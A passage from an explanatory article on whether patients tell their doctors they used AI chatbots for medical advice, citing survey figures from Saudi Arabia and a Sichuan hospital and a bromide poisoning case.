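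Fear of blame could also do medical harm if it makes people hide what they did. In the Saudi survey, 66.3% of those who answered a question about their doctor's opinion of AI hadn't told the doctor that they used it. At the Sichuan hospital, which supplied the chatbot, 80.6% of the users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor. The two groups differ in too many ways for this to prove that official approval makes people more open, and some of the Saudi patients may never have thought to mention it. But the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning took days to learn that he had used ChatGPT. A guide could ask people to tell their doctor what a chatbot advised, especially if they broke the guide's rules by following it.
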